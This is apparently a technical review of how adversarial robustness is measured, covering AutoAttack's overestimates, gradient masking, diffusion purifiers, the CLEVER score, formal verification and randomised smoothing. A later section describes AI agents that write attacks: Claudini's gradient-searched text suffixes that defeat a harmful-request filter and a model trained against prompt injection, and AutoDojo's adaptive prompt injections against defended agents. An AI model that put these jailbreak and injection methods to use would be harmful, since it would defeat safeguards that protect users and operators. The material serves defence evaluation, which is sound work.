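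The new attack also needs much less computation. On the top CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack averaged 5,810 forward passes and 1,431 gradient computations per image, while the new attack needed 108 and 65. AutoAttack took 114.6 hours on a single graphics processor for one of the top two models and 177 hours for the other. Part of the case for proxies is that attacks require too much computation, which is a weaker argument if a better attack can reduce it this much. The saving applies to models with useful gradients, because the new attack has no gradient-free part like Square Attack.

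An attack can go wrong even when a model's gradients work. Many attacks use the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct logit as their loss, aiming to raise the first and lower the second. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes models where one of these terms has a much larger gradient than the other, so the attack follows that term and neglects the other. The paper's remedy is the margin decomposition attack, which works on the two terms alternately before using the full loss. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, reports that this attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. This count suggests that AutoAttack often overstates robustness, but it does not show how large the errors are or whether they change the ranking of models.

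### Gradient masking by chance in TRADES

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training. It penalises a network for errors on the original images and for any difference between its outputs on an original image and on a perturbed copy. A setting called β controls the weight of the second penalty.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that the random seed alone can determine whether TRADES training masks the gradient. They compared two networks trained with the same settings on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

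| Training run | No attack | PGD, ten steps | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The unstable network's robust accuracy is about four points higher than the regular network's under PGD, but about ten points lower under AutoAttack. A developer who used PGD to choose between them would pick the less robust network, which also has the higher ordinary accuracy. In this case the full suite revealed the error, mainly because it includes Square Attack, which is the weakest of the four attacks on the regular network. If the suite's result on the unstable network depends mostly on such a weak attack, that network's true robust accuracy could be well below 10.4 percent.

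The problem is common at some ordinary settings. Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings and called a network unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 1, all of them were unstable. At β = 3, ten networks were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven with batches of 256, and none with batches of 512. At β = 6, only one network was unstable, and it was trained with batches of 128.

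To detect the masking, they used a check called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let x′ be the point where an attack stopped, and g the gradient of the loss at that point. Then

FOSC(x′) = max (z − x′) · g over all allowed inputs z.

FOSC is how much further the loss would rise within the budget if the slope at x′ held everywhere. For a maximum-norm budget ε around the original input x, it equals ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g, where g is the gradient of the loss at x′ and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. For example, if the classifier is s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b and the loss is −s, the gradient is (−3, −4). With ε = 0.3, FOSC after one PGD step of 0.1 is 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 = 1.4, so the loss can still rise. After three steps it is 2.1 − 2.1 = 0, and the loss can't rise any further within the budget.

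On a jagged loss surface, FOSC can stay high after many steps because the gradient keeps changing direction. In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply during training, while accuracy under PGD changed only slightly. In some rounds of training, the network classified perturbed images better than unaltered ones, so the attack used in training was making images easier to classify. Some networks later recovered without intervention, so the result depended on when the developer saved the network.

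FOSC needs an attack to supply x′, so it is a check on an attack, not an attack-free proxy. It also cannot detect every kind of masking. If a model rounds its scores, the gradient and FOSC are both zero almost everywhere, so the attack appears to have converged even though it has made no progress.

### Diffusion purification

The largest documented errors are in measurements of defences that clean an image before classifying it. One such defence, diffusion purification, adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in many small steps. This is meant to remove the adversarial change along with the noise.

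According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's designers tested it, a leading diffusion-based purification defence, using AutoAttack with estimated gradients and reported 70.64 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is close to the 71.07 percent scored by the top model on the 2024 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) then measured 46.84 percent, and found that PGD with gradients averaged over random draws succeeded more often than AutoAttack. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, heavy memory use and the defence's randomness.

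Some attackers avoid computing the purifier's gradient by treating the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. This works fairly well for blurring or JPEG compression, which alter an image only slightly, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers make substantial changes even to clean images. For these purifiers, the attacker is using the gradient of a function quite different from the one under attack.

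Other researchers had computed gradients they believed were exact, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in all the implementations they examined. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so these implementations recompute the steps when they need the gradient. Rounding in a popular library could make the recomputed steps run at slightly different times from the originals. Many implementations also averaged over too few random draws. With these problems fixed, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from a previously published 62.11 percent to 48.05 percent.

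That test purified each adversarial image only once, which is unreliable for a randomised defence. If an image fools the classifier after 20 percent of purifications, a single test will usually miss the failure, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Kassis and colleagues therefore also counted an image as broken if any of ten purified copies was misclassified. Chance errors explain little of the result, because the defence still classified 89 percent of unaltered images correctly under this rule.

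They used the rule to retest DiffPure and GDMP, a purifier that also uses the input image to guide the denoising. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, first as an earlier study reported it and then with corrected gradients. The standard attack was PGD in the earlier study and AutoAttack in the new one. The other two attacks were designed for diffusion purifiers.

| Attack | DiffPure, earlier | DiffPure, corrected | GDMP, earlier | GDMP, corrected |
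|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.9 | 17.2 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| DiffAttack | 33.8 | 15.6 | 37.7 | 3.9 |
| DiffHammer | 22.7 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 7.8 |

The correction changed the ranking of the two defences as well as their measured accuracy. Under the strongest attack on each defence, GDMP had 27.5 percent accuracy and DiffPure 22.7 percent in the earlier results. In the corrected results, DiffPure has 10.2 percent and GDMP 3.9 percent. GDMP's earlier lead was small for a test on 256 images and may have been due to chance. DiffPure's lead is clearer when each defence takes the majority vote of ten purified copies. DiffPure then keeps 38 to 39 percent accuracy, depending on the attack, and GDMP keeps 14 to 25 percent.

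DiffPure's ranking against other kinds of defence also changed. AutoAttack leaves Mądry's adversarially trained network from 2017 with 44 percent accuracy at the same budget. DiffPure first appeared about 27 points better. With corrected gradients, it is slightly better if the evaluator purifies each image once, slightly worse with a majority vote, and far worse if one failure in ten tries counts as a successful attack. The right rule depends on whether an attacker can keep trying, which a spam filter may allow but a login system may prevent by blocking someone after ten attempts.

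MimicDiffusion's measured robustness fell furthest. The defence generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The guidance is computed from a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. The original evaluation therefore attacked the defence without a meaningful gradient, and it reported 92.26 percent robust accuracy with one common classifier. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives, accuracy fell to 4.3 percent if one failure among 128 purified copies counted as a break, and to 27.73 percent with a majority vote. DiffPure keeps 39.45 percent with a majority vote on the same classifier, so MimicDiffusion is less robust than DiffPure, although it had seemed far more robust.

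Before the corrections, a proxy tested on these defences would have been judged against the wrong ranking, while a test on ordinary adversarially trained networks would hardly have been affected. Attack-based rankings are therefore a fair approximation of the ground truth for ordinary adversarially trained networks, except for near ties, but not for defences that are randomised or hard to differentiate through.

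### Other images and other attacks

Robust accuracy would be uncertain even if the attack were perfect, because the test images are only a sample. For a robust accuracy R measured on N images, the standard error is √(R(1 − R)/N). The 95 percent margin of error is about 6 points at 50 percent accuracy on 256 images, and 0.9 points at 70 percent accuracy on 10,000 images. Kassis and colleagues consider a difference of 1.17 points between two attacks insignificant, since it amounts to three images out of 256.

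Testing two models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which their results differ affect the gap. If the attack breaks exactly one of the two models on a share q of N images, the standard error of the gap is about √(q/N). With q at 10 percent and 10,000 images, the margin of error is about 0.6 points. Among the 30 CIFAR-10 models that Pan and colleagues list, 23 of the 29 gaps between neighbours in the ranking are smaller than this. A new set of test images could reorder many of these models, and would probably do so more often than the improved attack did, so a proxy that orders two of them differently from the attack is not necessarily wrong.

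Changing the type of attack can make a much larger difference. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, limited by a score of how different two pictures look to people instead of by a norm. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy with a majority vote fell to about 3 percent on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. Adversarial training of the classifier did not help, and accuracy with one such classifier was 0.78 percent. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the attack reduces the accuracy of standard purifiers to zero, and presents a new purifier that holds up substantially better. The new purifier's result was reported by its own designers, as DiffPure's 70.64 percent was.

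These low scores show that robustness to small maximum-norm changes is weak evidence of robustness to other changes that people would barely notice. AutoAttack's measurements could still be correct for its own threat model.

MultiRobustBench, a benchmark introduced by Dai and colleagues in 2023, examines this more broadly, testing 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, according to Talluri. When each model is judged by its worst result, accuracy is below random guessing. This is possible because an attacker can push a model towards wrong answers but cannot influence a random guess, which is right 10 percent of the time with ten classes. The result also depends on how strong the strongest attacks are.

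Talluri also concludes that new attacks can invert leaderboard rankings, and reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several norms. Model rankings therefore depend on the type of attack as well as the budget, and anyone who claims that a proxy predicts robustness should specify both.

### Can AI agents write adaptive attacks?

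Researchers found many of these errors only by studying a defence and writing a new attack on it. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no fixed suite could replace this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could do it.

They collected 51 implementations of published image defences that they could still run, and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. This threshold is lenient for measuring robustness. If a defence has 80 percent accuracy on unaltered images and no real robustness, an attack that lowers its accuracy to 39 percent breaks it, but 39 percent is still a very poor estimate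 of its accuracy under attack.

Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built one that worked in four stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 published defences running in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable, attacked 13 successfully with a single step and extended the attack to PGD on 11, a success rate of 21 percent. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result on the course exercises, 75 percent, but broke only 13 percent of the published defences. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

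Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. Other failures were closer to the difficulty Tramèr and colleagues had described. When following a defence's gradients did not lead to a successful attack, the agent never found the right fix.

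By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues had reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the published defences. Several agents together broke 37 percent of those defences and 87 percent of the exercises. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

More recent evidence comes from *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents wrote new algorithms for attacking language models. These attacks use a model's gradients to choose a short piece of text to add to its input. The agents started with 33 published algorithms and repeatedly proposed changes, tested them and built on the results. Against a model that filters harmful requests, their best algorithm succeeded on 80 percent of test requests, compared with 48 percent for the best published one. The best algorithm they developed on unrelated models succeeded every time against a model trained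 to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The best existing algorithm succeeded 82 percent of the time after automatic tuning.

Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning human ideas. On one test problem, Claude Opus 4.6 brought the attack's loss down to 0.12 with the whole library, but only to 2.12 when starting from a single algorithm. The loss function was also fixed in advance, whereas choosing a suitable loss was often the hardest part for Tramèr and colleagues. *Claudini* shows that agents can outdo people at improving the search, which undermines the claim that strong attacks always need human labour. It does not test whether agents can work out what to search for in an unfamiliar defence. The paper argues that such automated search should be the minimum standard for evaluating defences.

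An automated adaptive attack can be weaker than an old fixed one. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates adaptive prompt injections against defended AI agents. One defence, PIGuard, had reduced the fixed attacks' success rate to zero on every model tested. Against most defences that suppressed the fixed attacks, AutoDojo raised the success rate to a nontrivial level again, but against defences that were already weak, it sometimes did worse than the fixed attacks. *APEX* (2026) tried AutoDojo on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and reports little improvement over the original attacks. Evaluators therefore need to keep the fixed attacks in the suite.

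*Adaptive Adversaries* tests defended language models in 21 scenarios, with another language model as the attacker. The attacker succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of cases when only its first attempt counted, and in 8.3 to 19.0 percent when it had 15 rounds to learn from the replies. Different AI attackers also found different failures. Three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone.

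## Can the slope of the model's output replace an attack?

A failed attack doesn't show whether a better one would succeed. A limit on how steeply the model's scores can change would settle the question without a search, because a score that changes slowly can reach zero only after a large perturbation. Weng and colleagues built CLEVER on this idea and described it as the first attack-independent score that works for any neural network classifier. Its formula is a proven bound, but CLEVER estimates one of the numbers in the formula from random samples, and that estimate can be badly wrong.

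### The bound behind CLEVER

Let k be the class that the model predicts for an image x, and let j be another class. The gap between their logits is

g(x) = fₖ(x) − fⱼ(x).

The answer can change from k to j only if this gap falls to zero. Let L be the largest gradient norm of g anywhere within a distance R of x. Mathematicians call L a local Lipschitz constant. As the input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, the gap falls by at most L for each unit of distance, so

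g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖ whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ R.

The right-hand side stays positive while ‖δ‖ is below g(x)/L, so no smaller perturbation within R can make the model prefer j. To cover every wrong answer, we compute this for each class j and take the smallest result:

safe radius = min over j of min( gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ , R ).

As with a linear classifier, L uses the Euclidean norm of the gradient for Euclidean perturbations and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for maximum-norm perturbations. A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, but a straight line crosses only finitely many of them, and the argument holds on each segment between them. Hein and Andriushchenko proved the bound for smooth networks in 2017, and Weng and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks.

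The safe radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the boundary. Suppose the gap is 2 and its slope is 5 all the way to the boundary, but 20 at some other point in the ball. The boundary is 0.4 away, but the bound guarantees only 0.1. Overestimating L therefore only weakens the guarantee, while underestimating it can make the guarantee false.

One way to get a proven L is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change, then multiply those factors together. The product is often far too large. If ten layers can each double some change, the product is 1,024, even if no single change is doubled by all ten.

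### How CLEVER estimates the steepest slope

CLEVER replaces the proven L with an estimate:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R around the image, and compute the gradient norm of g at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values.
3. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a probability distribution to the maxima, and use its upper end as L.
5. Divide the gap g(x) by L. If the result is more than R, use R instead.

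The fourth step relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under certain conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Only one of them, the reverse Weibull family, has an upper limit. Its formula for the probability that a maximum is at most y is

G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)ᶜ ) for y < a,

where a is the upper limit, b sets the spread and c sets the shape. CLEVER chooses the a, b and c that make the observed maxima most likely.

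Suppose the gap is 2, five batches have maximum slopes of 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and the fitted curve ends at 5. The score is 2/5 = 0.4. The largest observed slope would have given 2/4.8, or about 0.42, so the fit corrects for some of what the samples missed. But it can only extrapolate from slopes like those in the samples. If the slope rises to 8 in a thin region that starts 0.1 from the image, the gap falls to 1.5 over the first 0.1, at a slope of 5, and reaches zero after another 0.19. The true distance is then 0.29, less than the estimated 0.4.

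Random sampling can easily miss steep regions near the image because almost all points in a high-dimensional ball lie near its surface. Weng and colleagues used a radius of R = 5. In a Euclidean ball of that radius with 3,072 dimensions, about 99.8 percent of uniformly drawn points are more than 4.99 from the centre. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the attacks found adversarial inputs at average distances of 0.16 to 0.29 from the original images.

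Weng and colleagues tested whether the maxima were consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution, and they were for at least 93 percent of images on every network. This supports the shape of the fitted curve, but it does not show that the curve ends at the true maximum. The theory also does not strictly cover ReLU networks, because their gradient takes only finitely many values. The maximum of a large enough batch is therefore the largest of these values and does not approach a smooth distribution.

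CLEVER avoids attacks, but it needs a lot of computation. Its 500 batches require 512,000 gradients for one image and one rival class, while AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and at most 5,000 further queries per image. On a graphics card of the time, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, so all 500 would take 24 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough, but even 50 need about 27 times as many gradients as AutoAttack.

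### The first results

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the distances that two attacks found on eleven networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits to search for the closest adversarial input, was the stronger of the two in the Euclidean norm. The table gives average Euclidean distances for untargeted attacks. Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's softened output probabilities, and the bounded-ReLU defence caps each unit's output.

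| Network | MNIST, attack | MNIST, CLEVER | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| Seven layers | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| Seven layers, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| Seven layers, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The average score is below the attack's distance for every network, as a lower bound should be. On CIFAR-10, the score also falls when the bounded-ReLU defence makes the network easier to attack. The two columns agree less well on ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67 for CIFAR-10 and 0.33 for MNIST, though four networks are too few to establish how well slopes rank models.

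For individual images, CLEVER often fails as a lower bound. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the Euclidean score was too large for 15 to 25 percent of images, depending on the target class. For each of these images, the attack had found an adversarial input inside the radius that CLEVER estimated to be safe. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small on Inception-v3, and on the other two ImageNet networks the score was too large for at most 4 percent of images. The worst average came from the one-layer CIFAR-10 network when the attacker aimed for the runner-up class, where the mean score was 0.599 but the attack needed a mean distance of only 0.262.

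Weng and colleagues suggest that a large difference between the CLEVER score and an attack's distance may mean a stronger attack exists. It may also mean the bound is loose. In the maximum norm, the score for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network was 0.002, and the better attack's distance was nine times that.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, answered in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* with a network on which the sampling fails completely. The network first rounds every input number up to the next multiple of 1/255:

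h(x) = ⌈255x⌉ / 255.

Most image files already store colours as multiples of 1/255, so h leaves an ordinary image unchanged. It moves the numbers in any other input by less than 1/255. The network therefore behaves almost as before and remains vulnerable. But h is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point, including all 512,000 samples. Dividing the gap by zero gives infinity, so CLEVER returns R, the highest possible score.

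The bound requires a finite L, but the jumps in a staircase have infinite slope, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The resulting function has a finite L and the bound holds for it, but random samples still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. On CIFAR-10 the ramps would have to be extremely narrow, since 512,000 samples of 3,072 numbers each give about 1.6 billion chances to land on one, but no finite number of samples can rule them out.

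Goodfellow also pointed out that computers store numbers with limited precision. Every computed function is therefore either constant or moves in tiny jumps, so no real program strictly satisfies the condition of the theorem. The output of a sigmoid unit levels off near 0 and 1, and in practice it can become so flat there that the computer rounds its gradient to zero.

Goodfellow's most important objection is that users can't detect from a CLEVER score when its assumptions fail, so they cannot tell whether a high score means the model is robust or the estimate is wrong. With an attack, an evaluator can at least remove the limit on the perturbation and check that the attack then succeeds.

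A user of CLEVER could add a simple check of this kind. If the gap differs between two points in the ball by more than L times the distance between them, L is too small. This would expose the staircase, because the gap changes from step to step while the estimated L is zero. It would miss subtler errors, because the slope between two random points is usually much gentler than the steepest slope. Weng and colleagues tested an older method that estimates L from such pairs. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network and the least likely class, it gave a maximum-norm distance of 0.153, but an attack succeeded at 0.033.

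### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that Goodfellow's concerns do not apply when CLEVER is used as intended, by a designer who knows how the network processes its input. CLEVER works with logits, so it avoids the flat gradients that arise when a network turns very large logits into probabilities. This solves the problem only at the last layer, because sigmoid units deeper in the network can still saturate.

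They also argued that sampling over a wide region is likely to escape any small area around the image where the gradient is masked. This helps against a defence that flattens the surface only near the image, but not against the staircase, which is flat everywhere. Sampling widely also means that most of the slopes are measured far from the image.

For layers with no usable gradient, they used the substitution from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's attacks, computing the gradient as if the layer left its input unchanged. They tested this on DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two transformations in front of it: reducing each colour to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. With random target classes, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with fewer colours and 0.278 with compression. The transformations no longer raised the score, which is the correct result if they add no robustness.

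This substitution fixes the staircase example, but only if someone has noticed the staircase and knows what to replace it with. An adaptive attack requires the same work, so CLEVER loses much of its advantage as an automatic score. The substitution also works poorly for layers that change their input substantially, as diffusion purifiers do. A defence such as k-winners-take-all spreads its abrupt changes through the whole network, so there is no single layer to replace.

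The reply also doesn't solve the statistical problem. The largest slope in a sample cannot exceed the true maximum, so before the fit is applied, sampling error can only make the model look more robust. The fit may correct this error or overcorrect it, and the user cannot tell which.

Weng and colleagues also derived a second version of the bound for smooth networks. It uses the gradient norm b at the image itself and the largest curvature a in the surrounding ball:

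safe radius = min( (−b + √(b² + 2ag)) / a , R ).

With g = 2, b = 5 and a = 10, the first expression is 0.31, compared with 0.4 for a function with no curvature. The slope b is now exact, but a is still a maximum that CLEVER must estimate from samples. On a CIFAR-10 network, the new score was higher than the old score for some images and lower for others. With random targets, the new score averaged 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the old score and 0.264 for the attack.

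### A loss-landscape score that caught two broken defences

A year later, a different score identified two weak defences that a standard attack had passed. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, measured how far a model's output can move within the perturbation budget. Their score is

ψ(x) = 1 / max D(P(x), P(x + δ)) over all allowed δ,

where P is the model's output as a set of probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A high ψ means that the output is stable.

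They convert logits to probabilities in an unusual way, dividing each logit by the largest absolute logit, adding 1, and scaling the results to sum to 1. Logits of 10, 8 and 5 become 2, 1.8 and 1.5, which scale to probabilities of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the probabilities, so a network cannot flatten the measured slope by producing enormous logits.

The table compares ψ with robust accuracy (in percent) under two 30-step attacks. One is PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses Carlini and Wagner's loss, which depends on the difference between logits. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Gradient inhibition is a defence that, like distillation, makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish.

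| Network | PGD | ψ | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 3.5 | 89.8 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, distillation | 97.1 | 70.5 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, gradient inhibition | 97.8 | 87.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 92.3 | 958.4 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.1 | 58.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, distillation | 72.3 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient inhibition | 79.7 | 70.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 39.6 | 182.6 | 38.7 |

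The second attack shows that distillation and gradient inhibition have almost no robustness. This matches their ψ, which is close to that of the undefended networks, but PGD makes them look more robust than adversarial training.

But the second attack led to the same conclusion with the same number of steps and only a different loss. The result is therefore evidence against PGD with cross-entropy, not against attacks in general. ψ is also not an attack-free proxy. Yu and colleagues find its maximum by gradient ascent over perturbations, as in PGD, so ψ is closer to another attack with a better-chosen loss. It could fail in the same way if a defence masked the gradient of that loss.

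ψ also did poorly at ranking networks with the same defence. Yu and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 architectures trained with a penalty on steep gradients. Their ψ scores were 86.5, 77.9 and 77.8, but their accuracies under the stronger attack were in the opposite order, at 14.8, 17.2 and 17.5 percent. Among the three adversarially trained versions, the network with the highest ψ had the lowest accuracy. The differences in accuracy are small, but they don't support the claim that ψ allows fair comparisons between architectures.

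The CLEVER and ψ results for distillation are compatible, although they seem to conflict because CLEVER gave the distilled CIFAR-10 network a higher score than the undefended one. A defence can move the boundary further away and still leave robust accuracy near zero. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, distillation increased their network's average maximum-norm distance to the closest adversarial inputs from 0.018 to 0.024, which is still inside a budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

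### Formal verification

A formal verifier calculates bounds that hold for every input in the allowed region, so it needs no random samples. It starts with the range of each input value and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer, to get a lower bound on the gap between the logits. If that bound is positive, the region contains no adversarial input.

The ranges are often too wide at first. Suppose an internal value z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the gap is 1.5 minus the outputs of two ReLU units, one fed z and the other −z. Each output can be as large as 1, so treating them separately gives a lower limit of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is too low to certify the input. But the two outputs are never positive together. If the verifier splits the problem at z = 0, one of the units outputs zero in each half, so the lower limit is 0.5 in both and the input is certified. Splitting the problem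 this way is called branch and bound.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with fast calculation of ranges on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first, answering 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Three tools solved all 186 questions about the 300-unit aircraft networks on which Reluplex was tested, each within 116 seconds. In the original tests, verification took from seconds to days.

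SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true, without proof, if those outputs stay within the limits. Its designer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". On 21 questions about image generators, the organisers penalised two of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, while the two leading tools had no penalties.

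Verification is now practical for some small image classifiers, especially those trained to be easy to verify. For the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each of four such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The figures are percentages.

| Budget | Network | Correct, no attack | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
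| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |

If the verifier settled every image that did not time out, the true robust accuracy of the standard network at 8/255 is between 35.5 and 36.8 percent. No attack or proxy can establish such a narrow range. At 2/255, the ranges are 66.0 to 72.6 percent for the standard network and 60.3 to 74.6 percent for the wide one, so we still can't tell which is more robust, even though the timeouts on the wide network alone used the equivalent of 17 days on one machine.

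The networks that verifiers can handle are also much less robust than the best networks they can't handle. The top model on the 2024 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard has 71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about twice the highest certified accuracy in the table for that budget. The 71 percent is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, but the known errors for such models are too small to explain the difference.

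Larger networks remain difficult to verify. On CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 80 percent of 200 questions. Its developers had proposed these questions, leaving out those that a simpler verifier could settle. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the perturbation budget for them is 1/255. The competition also includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allow changes to only one pixel.

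For language, two tools answered all 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. These classifiers read 30 numbers that another model computes from the sentence, so the proof covers a region of such numbers and not every possible rewording. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends verification to next-word prediction in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It widens its calculated limits by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed all known errors in 450 test cases but reduced the share of inputs certified at one budget from 54 to 40 percent. Because the factor was chosen by testing, the results are closer to a cautious estimate than to a proof.

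### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size by certifying a modified model. The smoothed model adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each copy, and gives the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the original network gives the top answer with probability p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

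σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

This is the same kind of bound that CLEVER uses. The score is Φ⁻¹(p), which is zero when p is one half, and its slope is at most 1/σ for any original network. Dividing the score by this slope limit gives the certified radius. The choice of noise fixes the limit in advance, so it doesn't have to be estimated as it does in CLEVER.

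The evaluator still has to estimate p by running the network on noisy copies of the input, but can calculate a reliable margin of error for that estimate. If all of 100,000 runs give the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 percent confidence, which certifies a radius of 3.8σ. A staircase in the network cannot invalidate this guarantee, because the method uses only the network's answers, not its gradients.

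For the same reason, smoothing works with a network of any size or design, as long as the evaluator can run it thousands of times per input. The network must also classify noisy images well, and more noise usually lowers accuracy. The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so a developer who deploys the original network gets no guarantee. Euclidean certificates are also weak in the maximum norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255.

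### Bugs in verifiers

A proof can be wrong if the verifier that produced it has an error, and the error may go unnoticed when no attack can break the certified input. At the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou certified every instance in a set of vision-transformer problems, but the results later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs within the budget while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the planted inputs that survived AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, which left 206. Any verifier that certifies one of these must have a bug. The planted inputs are hard to find because they lie in tiny regions. In one network, the correct answer returned after an average change of only 0.00026.

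The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. For one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of its modes, certified all nine cases with planted inputs. Both tools use a library that calculates ranges for each layer. For layers that average neighbouring values, the library's method was written for averaging windows that never overlap, and it gave wrong ranges without warning when they did. This was a silent failure like the one Goodfellow described, but it had a definite cause, and the library's developers fixed it.

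The test catches only fairly large errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made two verifiers skip some of their cases, and both still passed the test, certifying no planted inputs, until they skipped at least 38 percent of the cases.

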